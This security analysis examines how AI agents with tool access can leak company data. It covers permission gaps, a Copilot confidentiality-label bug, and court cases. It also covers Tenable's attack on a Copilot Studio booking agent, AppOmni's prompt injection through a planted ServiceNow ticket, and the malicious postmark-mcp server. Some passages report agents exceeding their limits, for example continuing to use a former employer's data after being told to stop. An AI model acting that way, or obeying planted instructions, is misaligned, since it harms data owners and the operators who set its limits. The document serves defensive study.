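For the later steps, DTEX recommends turning off browser plugins through central settings and denying command-line tools to staff who don't need them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* advises companies to keep a central list of approved tool servers, restrict which files the agent can open, and make connectors (links from the agent to services such as Slack) read-only by default. A read-only connector stops the agent from posting or sending through it, but the agent can still use it to search and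 collect data. Read-only connectors also don't limit what the agent does through the browser, which is how it reached Salesforce in DTEX's first test, so the company has to decide separately whether the agent may use the browser at all.

Monitoring is easiest in a company that has not approved the agent. DTEX found that Cowork left a similar pattern of activity on the computer in every test, so in such a company the pattern alone can justify an alert. Where the agent is approved, normal work produces the same pattern all day, so DTEX suggests comparing actual use with the policy. For example, if the policy allows only engineers to use the agent and bars it from cloud services, a salesperson's agent opening Salesforce stands out.

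### Why the permission checks pass

In DTEX's first test, the requests to Salesforce came from a browser in which the employee had already signed in, and Salesforce allowed them because the employee's account had access to the sales records. The mailbox likewise accepted a draft because it came from the owner's account. In the second test, the agent could read the files because it ran under the employee's account. The archive then went to a service that the agent contacts in its normal work, so a company that had approved the agent would probably have approved that destination too.

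Each check tests whether the account is allowed to perform a single action, but not whether the employee has a good reason for it or whether the five steps are acceptable together. Reading a sales record, writing a draft and uploading a file to an approved assistant are all normal on their own.

The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to have each employee sign in separately. This only limits the theft to data that employee could already open, and the limit disappears if the agent has broader access than its user. Filters for prompt injection don't help either, because the instructions come from the employee rather than from planted text. DTEX maps its tests onto Willison's three conditions for data theft and counts the user's own instructions as exposure to untrusted content, which stretches the term.

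Controls based on amounts and patterns are more likely to catch this, but they depend on knowing what is normal for each person. Desmond gives the example of a user who regularly downloads sensitive files to work on them locally. Another download by that user's agent would hardly stand out in the cloud service's records. Without monitoring on the user's computer, the company would not see what happened to the files next.

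### When confidentiality labels fail

Companies can add a check based on the data instead of the person. They label an email or file, for example as "confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule controls what programs may do with it. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft says such rules can stop Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, from processing certain prompts, files and emails.

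Data loss prevention (DLP) rules failed in Copilot Chat early in 2026. The chat's "work tab" summarised emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the emails carried confidentiality labels. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes this to a code error. Microsoft did not specify the error, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

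The fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, first came to light on 21 January (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). Microsoft had publicly confirmed it by 19 February, when Willing (2026) covered it in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* says that Microsoft had started to roll out a fix, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says that the company had already deployed it and was monitoring the situation. Office Watch adds that Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected. According to TechRadar, inboxes were unaffected, though Copilot could presumably read incoming messages that were part of a sent thread.

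Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). But the companies had set up the rules to keep certain emails away from the assistant even when the user could read them. An employee intent on theft could already open their own sent emails. Because of the fault, the assistant would also read and summarise the confidential ones for them.

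A label of this kind works only if every program that handles the email checks for the label and enforces it. A company that needs a firm limit should keep the data where the agent's account cannot reach it, and use labels as a second layer of protection. It should also run its own test of the rules by putting harmless labelled emails in every folder and asking the assistant about them. The test should cover every folder because checking only the inbox would have missed this fault, and the company should repeat it after updates.

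### Cases on the public record

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an employee deliberately using an agent with tool access to collect and remove an employer's data, though two court cases come close.

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The complaint alleges that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). About six weeks earlier, he allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026). He allegedly also asked about building addresses and calendars (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee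 Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, the OpenAI employee used a company agent to search for the kind of information that many employees have an innocent reason to request. The court papers quote his prompts, so a record of them survived, but OpenAI had not told Fortune whether they raised any alarm before staff found the recorder. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Neither method requires an agent. He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

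The other case, Capconvert v. Brown, is a civil lawsuit in California. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, alleges that its employee Benjamin Brown secretly built a competing business while working there and used Capconvert's confidential information to develop AI models. The court temporarily barred him from using Capconvert's information or any AI agents developed or prompted with it. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the court granted a longer-lasting preliminary injunction in late May 2026, after finding that Capconvert was likely to succeed.

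In July a magistrate judge found that Brown had violated the temporary order because his agents went on using his former employer's data. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, says that Brown admitted the continued use but called it leftover background activity. He said he had told the agent to stop and to disable its scheduled jobs. The judge held that Brown had a duty not to use such agents at all, and wrote that his distinction between his own actions and the agent's "rings hollow". The ruling does not settle whether Brown stole trade secrets.

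In other cases involving AI, the person only asked a chatbot for advice. In the OpenAI case, investigators also found that a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife contained prompts about building a recorder. The complaint does not charge her. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* reports that a former FBI supervisor accused of theft had consulted ChatGPT about leaving the country. Restricting an agent's tools would not have changed either episode, because a chatbot used this way has no access to the employer's systems.

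Some leaks also appear to be unintentional. According to *Cos. Must Update Protocols To Protect Trade Secrets From AI* (Ostroff, 2026), Meta confirmed in March 2026 that an agent used by one of its employees had exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for two hours. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's stored variables instead and leaked working passwords.

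The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that insider misuse of agents is rare. Companies often handle employee theft privately. Because an agent usually works under the employee's account, an investigator who finds a suspicious download may also never learn that an agent carried it out.

### Who gave the instruction?

Suppose a data warehouse's logs show that a support employee's account retrieved 4,000 customer records one afternoon and then created an email containing them. The logs would look the same whether the employee asked the agent for exactly that, the employee asked how many refunds were late and the agent fetched far more than it needed, or the agent followed an instruction planted in a customer's ticket.

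DTEX explains that records from the employee's computer can show which program started an action, and so whether the agent or the person performed it. They don't show why the agent acted. CyberScoop notes that if a company does not log and review prompts, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent went wrong by itself or followed a malicious instruction.

To distinguish the three explanations, the investigator needs the employee's messages, everything else the model read (including tool descriptions and tool results), and each tool call with its inputs. If the request for the records first appears in the employee's messages, it points to the employee. If it first appears in the text of a ticket, it points to an outsider. If it appears in neither, the agent probably made an error. Approval logs also help, but they look the same whether the employee intended a call or approved it without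 reading it.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping this kind of record at every stage between the user's prompt and the final answer. They would log the source of each document the agent retrieves and flag tool results that contain commands where there should only be data. Both measures would help investigators find a planted instruction. Their list of 14 threats includes deliberate misuse by users. It is a position paper, and they did not test how often such logs would lead an investigator to the right answer.

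Even complete logs can leave an employee's intent unclear. An employee who is about to resign might ask the agent to "get my accounts ready for handover", and the agent might copy every customer file. The prompt is consistent with theft and with an honest request that the agent took too far. The investigator then has to look outside the logs, for example at whether the employee had a handover to prepare and what they did with the files afterwards.

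An agent's confession or denial needs checking against the logs, because a model can produce a plausible account of its past actions without having any record of them. The record in the Capconvert case contains what seems to be a prompt telling an agent that it had broken its most important rule on 26 February and "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Brown explained that he wanted to make clear to any agent he worked with that it must not open Capconvert's files. According to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026), a legal blog post about the case, another bot "disputed" that the access had taken place.

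An outside provider may hold those logs. ComplexDiscovery reports that a federal appeals court, ruling on a preliminary record about an AI shopping agent, concluded that the user who sent the agent was probably the one accessing another company's systems. The agent's operator might then not be a party to a lawsuit, even though it holds the prompts and the record of the agent's actions. A company that uses an outside provider should therefore agree with it in advance on what the provider keeps, for how long, and how the company can get it.

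Both courts held the user responsible, but that does not establish intent. The Capconvert judge could find that Brown had violated the order without deciding whether he wanted the agent to continue. An employer that accuses someone of deliberate theft still has to show what that person asked the agent to do.

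## Agents that hold more access than the person asking

Many agents sign in to company systems with their own account or the account of the employee who built them. If that account can open records that the person typing the request cannot, the person may get those records just by asking. Unlike an employee who misuses their own access, this person gets data the company had decided to withhold from them, and the agent acts as a confused deputy.

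In a February post on Copilot Studio, its product for building agents without programming, Microsoft (2026) describes a support team member who builds a help-desk agent and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool. The builder turns off the sign-in requirement because only colleagues will use the agent. If the agent's tools run on the builder's credentials, every user gets the builder's permissions. Microsoft says it repeatedly sees misconfigurations like these in real companies, but it gives no figures. Builders often use their own credentials for convenience during testing and then publish the agent unchanged. A forgotten agent can still answer requests using the builder's permissions.

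An employee can find this gap by accident and later exploit it on purpose. In an invented example from a Hacker News article (2026) contributed by the security vendor Wing Security, a new marketing employee asks a shared agent why customers are leaving. The answer includes detailed data on particular customers, which the employee's own account could not have opened. The article's claim that nothing was misconfigured is too generous, since the company gave the agent broad access and then let people without that access use it.

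### A booking agent that gave away card details

The security company Tenable tested how far written rules restrict such an agent. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), its researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and connected it to a file of fake customers and card details in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. The agent could create a booking, send the customer a summary, edit the booking and answer questions about the price of extras without a human intermediary.

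According to SecurityBrief UK's *Tenable hack of Copilot AI agent exposes fraud risks* (2025), the researchers tried to limit the agent by instructing it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. They also gave it a function that fetches a single booking by its reservation number, instead of one that returns a list, expecting this to restrict each customer to one booking at a time.

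The agent broke both limits. It at first declined to reveal its tools, but listed them all when the researchers reworded the request. They then asked for the bookings under three consecutive reservation numbers. The agent ran the fetching function once for each number and returned all three bookings in one message, including the card details. SecurityBrief UK attributes the disclosure to malicious instructions, but Tenable says a straightforward request was enough.

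The researchers got the free trip by sending one more message, telling the agent to change the price of their booking from $1,000 to $0. The agent had editing rights so that customers could change their dates or number of guests, but those rights also let it change the price. Tenable calls this message a prompt injection, although the researchers typed it directly to the agent instead of planting it in something the agent would read later.

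Tenable tested a single agent that it designed itself, and it sells a product for finding such weaknesses. It does not report how many attempts failed or how many real agents have the same set-up. The retrieval of other people's bookings is still convincing because it needed no special wording and used the function as it normally works. The researchers played customers, but an employee using an internal agent would be in the same position if the agent's account had more access than their own.

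### Why a written instruction is not an access check

An access check is ordinary software that runs before a request reaches the data. It uses the caller's identity to look up which records they may open, and blocks access to the rest. The result doesn't depend on how the caller words the request.

An instruction to verify the customer's identity gives no such guarantee. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. The instruction makes the agent more likely to refuse, but the customer can then reword the request and try again.

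Another weakness of Tenable's instruction was that none of the functions Tenable describes could confirm who a customer was. At best, the model could have requested a name and assessed whether the answer seemed right. Tenable does not say whose account the SharePoint connection used, but that account could evidently read every booking and change any price, so SharePoint would not have blocked the agent's requests to do either.

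OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* therefore advises developers to enforce authorisation in the systems behind the agent rather than rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore, classifies a tool's failure to verify the user's identity or permissions as a tool malfunction, and puts attackers' manipulation of an agent in a separate category. The distinction is useful because it identifies the part that needs repair. In Tenable's experiment, the fetching function could have checked that the booking belonged to the signed-in customer before returning anything, which would have made an instruction to the model unnecessary.

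### One request through two designs

Suppose a support employee looks after customers in the north of the country. The company's data warehouse lists 40 late refunds, but the employee's own account can open only the 6 that belong to northern customers. The employee asks the AI support agent for all late refunds.

In the first design, the agent uses a single service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The model issues a query for late refunds, and the tool server signs in to the warehouse with the service account. That account can read records from every region, so the warehouse returns all 40. The employee sees 34 records that they could not have read with their own account, and the warehouse's log lists only the service account.

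In the second design, the employee signs in to the warehouse when the agent first needs it. The tool server receives an access token in the employee's name and uses it for the query. Even if the model issues the same query as before, the warehouse applies the employee's permissions and returns 6 records. Rewording the request cannot raise that number, because the model has no part in the permission check.

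| Who starts the agent | Where the request for all late refunds comes from | Records returned with a service account | Records returned with the user's own rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support employee | The employee types it | 40 | 6 |
| A manager who may see every region | The manager types it | 40 | 40 |
| The same manager | The employee has planted it in a ticket that the agent reads | 40 | 40 |

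The first row corresponds to the Copilot Studio case. With the second design, a customer who asked for three consecutive reservation numbers would have received at most their own booking. This works only if the booking system can recognise each customer and apply permissions to individual records. If every customer's account could read all the bookings, requiring customers to sign in would not protect them.

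Checking who owns the record would not prevent the free trip, because customers are entitled to edit their own bookings. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's edits to particular fields, even if the company has to split up its data stores to do so. The company would then store the price where customers could not change it.

The second design makes no difference in the last row. The manager is allowed to see all 40 records, so the warehouse correctly returns them, even though the employee wrote the request. If the agent then copies the records into the ticket, the employee can read them there.

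### Text that waits for a colleague with more access

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, described an attack of this kind on Now Assist. Now Assist is the AI assistant in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT tickets and other internal requests. By default, its agents follow the second design and run with the rights of whoever started them.

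Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads and categorises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. Costello then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and had that user file a ticket whose description contained hidden instructions for an agent.

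When the administrator had the first agent process this ticket, the agent followed the planted instructions and called on the second agent for help. The two agents copied the contents of a protected ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

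The permission checks passed because the administrator was allowed to read the protected ticket and edit the other one. The checks tested the rights of the person who had started the agent, but the request came from the person who had written the ticket. This attacker is an insider with a valid login who works by planting text, as an outside customer might. These two types of attacker usually appear separately in threat models.

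Three default settings allowed the first agent to recruit the second. ServiceNow's default language model supported this kind of cooperation, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and published agents were visible to each other. Costello found that administrators often did not realise their agents were on the same team.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. It has since updated its documentation to describe the risks of these settings more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). The permission checks did work as ServiceNow had designed them. The defaults are harder to defend on that ground, because publishing two agents in the same place lets them recruit each other even if the administrator never chose to allow it.

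AppOmni recommends four measures, and each acts on a different step of the attack.

| Measure | Effect on the planted ticket | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Require a person's approval before a tool edits records or sends email (supervised mode) | The administrator can see the copying before it happens | The administrator may approve without reading |
| Leave off the system setting that forces an agent to run all its tools without approval if any one of them does | Supervised tools stay supervised | Tools already set to run without approval |
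| Put agents with different tasks in separate teams | The categorising agent cannot recruit the one that edits records | Whatever the agents within one team can do together |
| Compare each agent's actions with its original task | Copying stands out when the task was to categorise | The data may be gone before anyone reacts |

The setting in the second row is already off by default. AppOmni sells a product for the last measure, but the other three only require configuration changes. Separate teams seem the most dependable of the four, since they work even when the model follows the planted text and the administrator isn't paying attention.

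ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes another control, called role masking. The administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent runs with only those of the user's roles that are on the list. An agent for sorting tickets would then be unable to make anyone an administrator, even when an administrator had started it. Role masking would do less to prevent the copying, because the sorting agent needs permission to read tickets and the second agent needs permission to update them.

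David C recommends a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. In Costello's demonstration, the agent would have lost access to the protected ticket when it opened the low-privileged user's ticket, so it could not have followed the planted instruction to copy the protected one. But the agent could no longer compare a ticket with related ones that the ticket's author isn't allowed to see, and such comparisons may be part of the reason for using an agent. The rule also gets complicated when several people have written in the same ticket, because the agent would have to work with only the rights they all share.

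### When the user's own rights are too broad

Even with per-user rights, the access that a user can give an agent is often much wider than the task requires. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar. The user has to grant access to the whole calendar service, which could let the agent read and change every other event. An agent that works through a browser likewise sees everything on the page. Under *AC4A*, applications would define their resources in finer detail, so that a user could grant access to only part of them.

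An agent can also expose restricted data in a shared conversation. Suppose a manager asks an agent in a team channel why the salary budget has gone up. The agent correctly uses the manager's rights to retrieve the salaries, but then posts the answer where the whole team can read it. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that permissions are checked when the agent retrieves the data but not when it replies. It proposes making authorisation depend on everyone who will see the output. Until products support that, a company can have agents reply privately to requests that involve restricted data.

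### The case for shared accounts

Shared accounts are common despite these risks. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 people, sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity management for agents. Asked how an agent is identified when it acts, 43 per cent said their organisation used shared or generic service accounts, and 31 per cent said agents ran under a human user's identity. Only 36 per cent said agents had dedicated identities. Many organisations use several of these methods at once. Aembit gains from alarming results, but the figures fit Microsoft's account of what it finds in practice.

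One reason is that shared accounts are easier to set up. A single credential serves everyone, and no user sees a sign-in prompt. Half of Baron's respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering work, and another third didn't know. Baron suggests that this effort makes shared accounts and inherited permissions tempting. User sign-in is also unavailable in some places. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio supports it in Microsoft Teams, SharePoint and a company's own website, but not in a mobile app.

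Using the builder's credentials is reasonable for harmless information. Microsoft accepts them for looking up a support team's phone number or a weather forecast, and recommends user sign-in where a tool must restrict data to particular people. The danger is that teams expand an agent's use beyond its original purpose. In a July post on least privilege, Microsoft (2026) describes teams that give an agent broad read access and later want it to fix the problems it finds. They then add more access than the agent needs instead of redesigning its role.

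Background work is a stronger argument, because an agent that sorts tickets overnight has no user present to sign in. Copilot Studio lets administrators forbid the use of builders' credentials, but Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents then fail, because each tool call needs a live user. Such an agent does need an account that belongs to no particular user, but the account doesn't have to be shared with other agents or have broad rights. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and roles for small tasks such as creating a draft ticket. If a job occasionally needs more, the agent can receive extra rights that expire when the job ends.

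Giving an agent an account with few permissions also limits the damage from instructions planted in the text it reads. If nobody can send the overnight agent a request, no employee can use its access by asking. Someone can still plant instructions in a ticket, but if the agent can only read open tickets and draft replies, an attacker gains little access that way.

Some tasks need more access than the asker has, even when the asker is present. For these tasks, ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a fixed "AI user" account, which lets an agent finish a task that would fail with the asker's own rights. For example, an employee may need to know whether the company has paid a supplier but not be allowed to browse the accounts. The company could give the agent a tool that takes an invoice number and returns only "paid" or "unpaid". The tool would still have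 to check that the employee may ask about that invoice, because Tenable's agent also had a function that looked up one record at a time.

To make that check, the tool needs the user's identity, which the client should pass on from the user's sign-in, separately from anything the model writes. If the model fills in the name, an employee might get it to enter someone else's. The log should record both the agent's account and the user it acted for, as Microsoft advises. Many companies could not reconstruct this today. Only 32 per cent of Baron's respondents said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a human's.

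Before moving its existing agents to user sign-in, a company should find out which accounts they use. Microsoft's descriptions of the default in Copilot Studio conflict. Its February post says tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also that certain tools default to the builder's. A notice reposted by itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the general release date for the control that blocks builders' credentials, and says the control is off unless an administrator turns it on. Turning it on immediately switches every tool in the affected environments to user sign-in, so Microsoft advises preparing builders and users beforehand. The company must also identify its background agents and give them suitable accounts before the switch, or they will stop working.

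## The publisher who turned postmark-mcp against its users

Restricting an agent to its user's rights doesn't help if the tool server that exercises those rights is hostile. In September 2025, the publisher of a tool server called postmark-mcp changed its code to send an outside address copies of the emails that agents sent through it. Koi, the security company that found the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

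Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as password resets and receipts. Its developers wrote an experimental MCP server that lets an agent send email from a customer's Postmark account. Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* announced the server, which users downloaded from the code-sharing site GitHub. Postmark had not put it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, so the name postmark-mcp was still free. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that publishing on npm takes little more than an account.

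### Ten days in September

The publisher copied Postmark's code and uploaded the first version to npm on 15 September, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). The code still named a Postmark employee as its author. About 15 harmless versions followed in quick succession. On 17 September the publisher released version 1.0.16, which had one new line of code that blind-copied emails to an outside address, so the other recipients could not see that address. Version 1.0.18, the last one known, appeared the same day.

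Koi's monitoring software flagged the change, and its researchers contacted the publisher, who did not reply but had deleted the package from npm by the time Koi published its findings on 25 September. Since 26 September, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, has listed versions 1.0.16 and later as malicious. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from users' computers, where it would keep copying emails until someone uninstalled it.

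In the code that Snyk published for version 1.0.18, only one of the server's two tools for sending email added the blind copy, so Koi's claim that the server copied every email is too broad. That tool sent messages written by the agent, while the other filled in a ready-made template. The server also had no access to anyone's inbox, and emails that a company's website sent directly through Postmark never passed through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* is therefore wrong that the new line let the server reset passwords and gave it access to all emails. A copied email could still contain a password-reset link, a contract or a customer's details.

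### Two days, 15 versions and "months"

The Hacker News dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the publisher released all 15 harmless versions within two days. That left users hardly any record to trust, although Koi writes that the package worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily work, and Postmark says that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". Users more likely trusted the package because of Postmark's name and the publisher's own profile. The publisher's GitHub page showed a working developer with several ordinary projects, and the same npm account had 31 other packages.

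BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* says the publisher maintained the harmless server "over several months". The upload dates rule this out. The error may come from Koi's general warnings that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and that a company may not notice its emails being copied for months. The malicious versions were on npm for about eight days. A forgotten installation could have run for longer, but none of the accounts reports one.

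The claim that someone had compromised the publisher's account comes from NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025). It gives no evidence, and it also says that the same "attacker-controlled account" published every version, including the harmless ones. Koi concluded that the publisher made the change without hacking anything. The stolen emails went to a domain that seemed to belong to another of the publisher's projects, and the publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* also attributes the change to the publisher. Koi's conclusion is better supported, although the publisher has never explained the change and no court has examined the case.

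Microsoft (2026) describes a real takeover of an npm account at Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The attacker gained control of a maintainer's account that could publish across the whole project, and used it to alter packages in bulk. Stronger sign-in rules for publishers can prevent that kind of attack. GitHub announced such rules for npm after several attacks in September 2025, but they would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose publisher was using their own account. Semgrep also points out that the new rules don't address people's willingness to install packages from someone other than the product's maker.

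Whether Postmark itself had been hacked was also unclear at first. The first version of Snyk's report, which SnykSec republished as *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, noted that Postmark's code on GitHub had gone offline within the previous hour. Postmark then stated that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own services were secure and unaffected. Postmark has an interest in saying so, but its statement fits Koi's finding that the package was a copy, and the official code was available again by early October.

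### How many companies it reached

Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. The two figures are compatible because the package was on npm for only about ten days. Koi also estimated that 300 organisations were using the server and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi called these estimates guesses, but some later reports repeated them without explaining how Koi reached them.

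Koi starts with 1,500 downloads and assumes that 20 per cent led to active use, each by a different organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumes that each organisation sent between 10 and 50 emails a day through the server, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine and BeyondMachines both give the number of downloads as 15,000, but 20 per cent of that would be 3,000 organisations, not 300.

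Downloads are also a poor measure of users. npm's *numeric precision matters* explained in 2014 that download counts include automated build servers, mirrors that copy the registry, and robots that download every package for analysis. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how attackers exploit this by publishing many harmless versions, each of which triggers more automatic downloads. There is no evidence that the publisher of postmark-mcp did this on purpose, but releasing many versions would have inflated the count in the same way. If the publisher released every version from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, the 1,643 downloads average fewer than 90 per version, and robots could account for many of them.

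Other signs point to a small number of users. Dave Ferguson of the software-security company ReversingLabs noted that Postmark's official GitHub project had only two stars, which users give to projects they like, and one person following its changes. He suggested that the attack might have been a test. ReversingLabs' scan record for version 1.0.18, *postmark-mcp*, shows that no other public package was built on that version. This is weaker evidence, because people usually run a tool server directly rather than build other packages on it. Koi did not name any affected organisation, and the figure of 300 may well be too high. For a company that did use the server, the contents of its emails matter more than the number of victims.

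### The path through the trust boundaries

Suppose the support agent from the earlier examples uses postmark-mcp. An employee asks it to tell a customer that a refund is on its way. The model calls the email tool with the customer's address and a suitable message. If the client asks for approval, the employee sees the correct address and message and has no reason to refuse. The tool server then adds the outside address, signs in to Postmark with the company's access token and sends the email. The confirmation sent to the model lists only the customer as the recipient.

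The model did what the employee asked, and nobody had planted an instruction for it. The server added the address itself after the model had made its call, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says that the new line "told agents" to copy the emails. Snyk describes the attack as a backdoor in the code rather than one that works through prompts. A filter for prompt injection would have found nothing in the ticket, the tool description or the result, and a scanner that reads only tool descriptions would have missed the backdoor too.

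| Trust boundary | What crossed it | Why it got through | Control that could act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| From npm to the user's computer, at installation | A copy of Postmark's tool server under Postmark's name | npm let an unrelated developer use the name | An approved list that gives the official source of each server |
| From npm to the user's computer, at an update | A version with one extra line | Many users run the newest version without reading the code | Review of each update, with versions fixed in between |
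| From the client to the tool server | The recipient and message the employee wanted | The call was correct | None, because the address was not yet there |
| From the tool server to Postmark | The same email with a hidden recipient | The token was valid and blind copies are normal | A limit on recipients, enforced outside the tool server |
| From Postmark to the outside | A copy for the publisher | Postmark delivered the email as instructed | A check of Postmark's logs, which finds the copying afterwards |

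Controls on network traffic would have done little to stop the copying. The server needed to contact only Postmark, as it did in normal use, so a sandbox that blocked every other address would still have let the emails through. Snyk advised companies to block the publisher's domain on their own networks while they investigated, but that would not have stopped the copying either, because Postmark's machines delivered the copies. The copies might therefore never have passed through a company's own filters for outgoing mail.

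### Where a company could have stopped it

A list of approved servers could have stopped the attack at the first step if whoever compiled it had checked Postmark's own documentation. Reading the code would not have been enough, because the early versions were copies of the official server and contained no malicious code. Semgrep points out that installing the official server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.

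A server's name is a poor guide to whether it is official. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a study of MCP software generally, found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only by additions such as "mcp" or "server". In 80.6 per cent of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers may be honest, but a user cannot tell from the name which of them makes the underlying product. Errico and colleagues cite two packages on PyPI, the Python package registry, that offered an MCP server for Slack when Slack had no official one. They add that a listing in the official MCP registry proves only that the publisher owns a particular web domain or GitHub project, since nobody has to review the code before it is listed.

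Postmark has cut its server's outside dependencies to three and fixed each to an exact version. It also now publishes the server on npm under a prefix reserved for its parent company, ActiveCampaign, which helps users who know to look for it. In June 2026 someone published a package under the name of the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database, but without the official prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that this package sent details of the user's computer to an outside address as soon as it was installed. The package's author described it as research into this kind of name confusion.

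An official package can also become malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) covers the MCP server of Postman, a developer tools company unrelated to Postmark. In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, compromised the package and added code that stole access tokens. An approved list would have let this update through, so companies also need to control updates.

The simplest such control is to pin the version, so that the computer keeps running the one the company has checked. This would have protected anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 or earlier. But the harmless versions of postmark-mcp were current for only two days, while the malicious ones were available for about eight. A company that installed and pinned a malicious version would have kept the malicious code, so pinning works only if someone has examined the version first.

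Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous one would have revealed the new line immediately, even to a reviewer who knew little about the server, but few companies read every update to every package. It takes less work to wait before installing a release, for example until it is two weeks old. A two-week wait would have kept out every version of postmark-mcp, because the package disappeared after ten days. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it relies on someone else finding the problem in the meantime.

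A limit on recipients could have stopped the copying even after the malicious version was running. The company might let the support agent email only the customer whose ticket is open. This check must run after the tool server has prepared the email, either in a separate program that forwards it to Postmark or at Postmark itself, because a check between the client and the tool server would be given only the customer's address. A company without such a limit could still have found the copies by searching Postmark's logs for unfamiliar recipients, as Koi and Postmark recommended.

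### How much of this is an AI problem?

An ordinary software package for sending email could have copied messages in the same way, without any agent. Semgrep describes the attack as an established method of targeting developers "with a MCP twist". Some of the differences between MCP servers and ordinary packages that security specialists described to ReversingLabs are weaker than they sound. Dhaval Shah of ReversingLabs said that one malicious line in an MCP server runs hundreds of times a day without human review, though the same is true of a line in the software behind a busy online shop. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said that companies can roll back an ordinary package, whereas a rogue MCP server can manipulate all connected workflows. In this case, uninstalling the server was enough to end the copying.

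The agent does change who installs such software. Errico and colleagues explain that connecting two systems used to require engineers, who read the documentation and did a security review. With MCP, a product manager can connect an email server and a data warehouse in an afternoon. Koi says these servers don't appear in companies' software inventories and don't go through the usual supplier checks. It is not known how many postmark-mcp users installed it this way.

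An agent also carries data between systems, so a hostile email server can receive any warehouse records that the agent copies into a reply. Shen and colleagues warn that a compromised MCP server affects every agent that connects to it. This applies most strongly to a server that many people share. Each postmark-mcp user installed a separate copy, and the harm depended on what that user's agent put in its emails.

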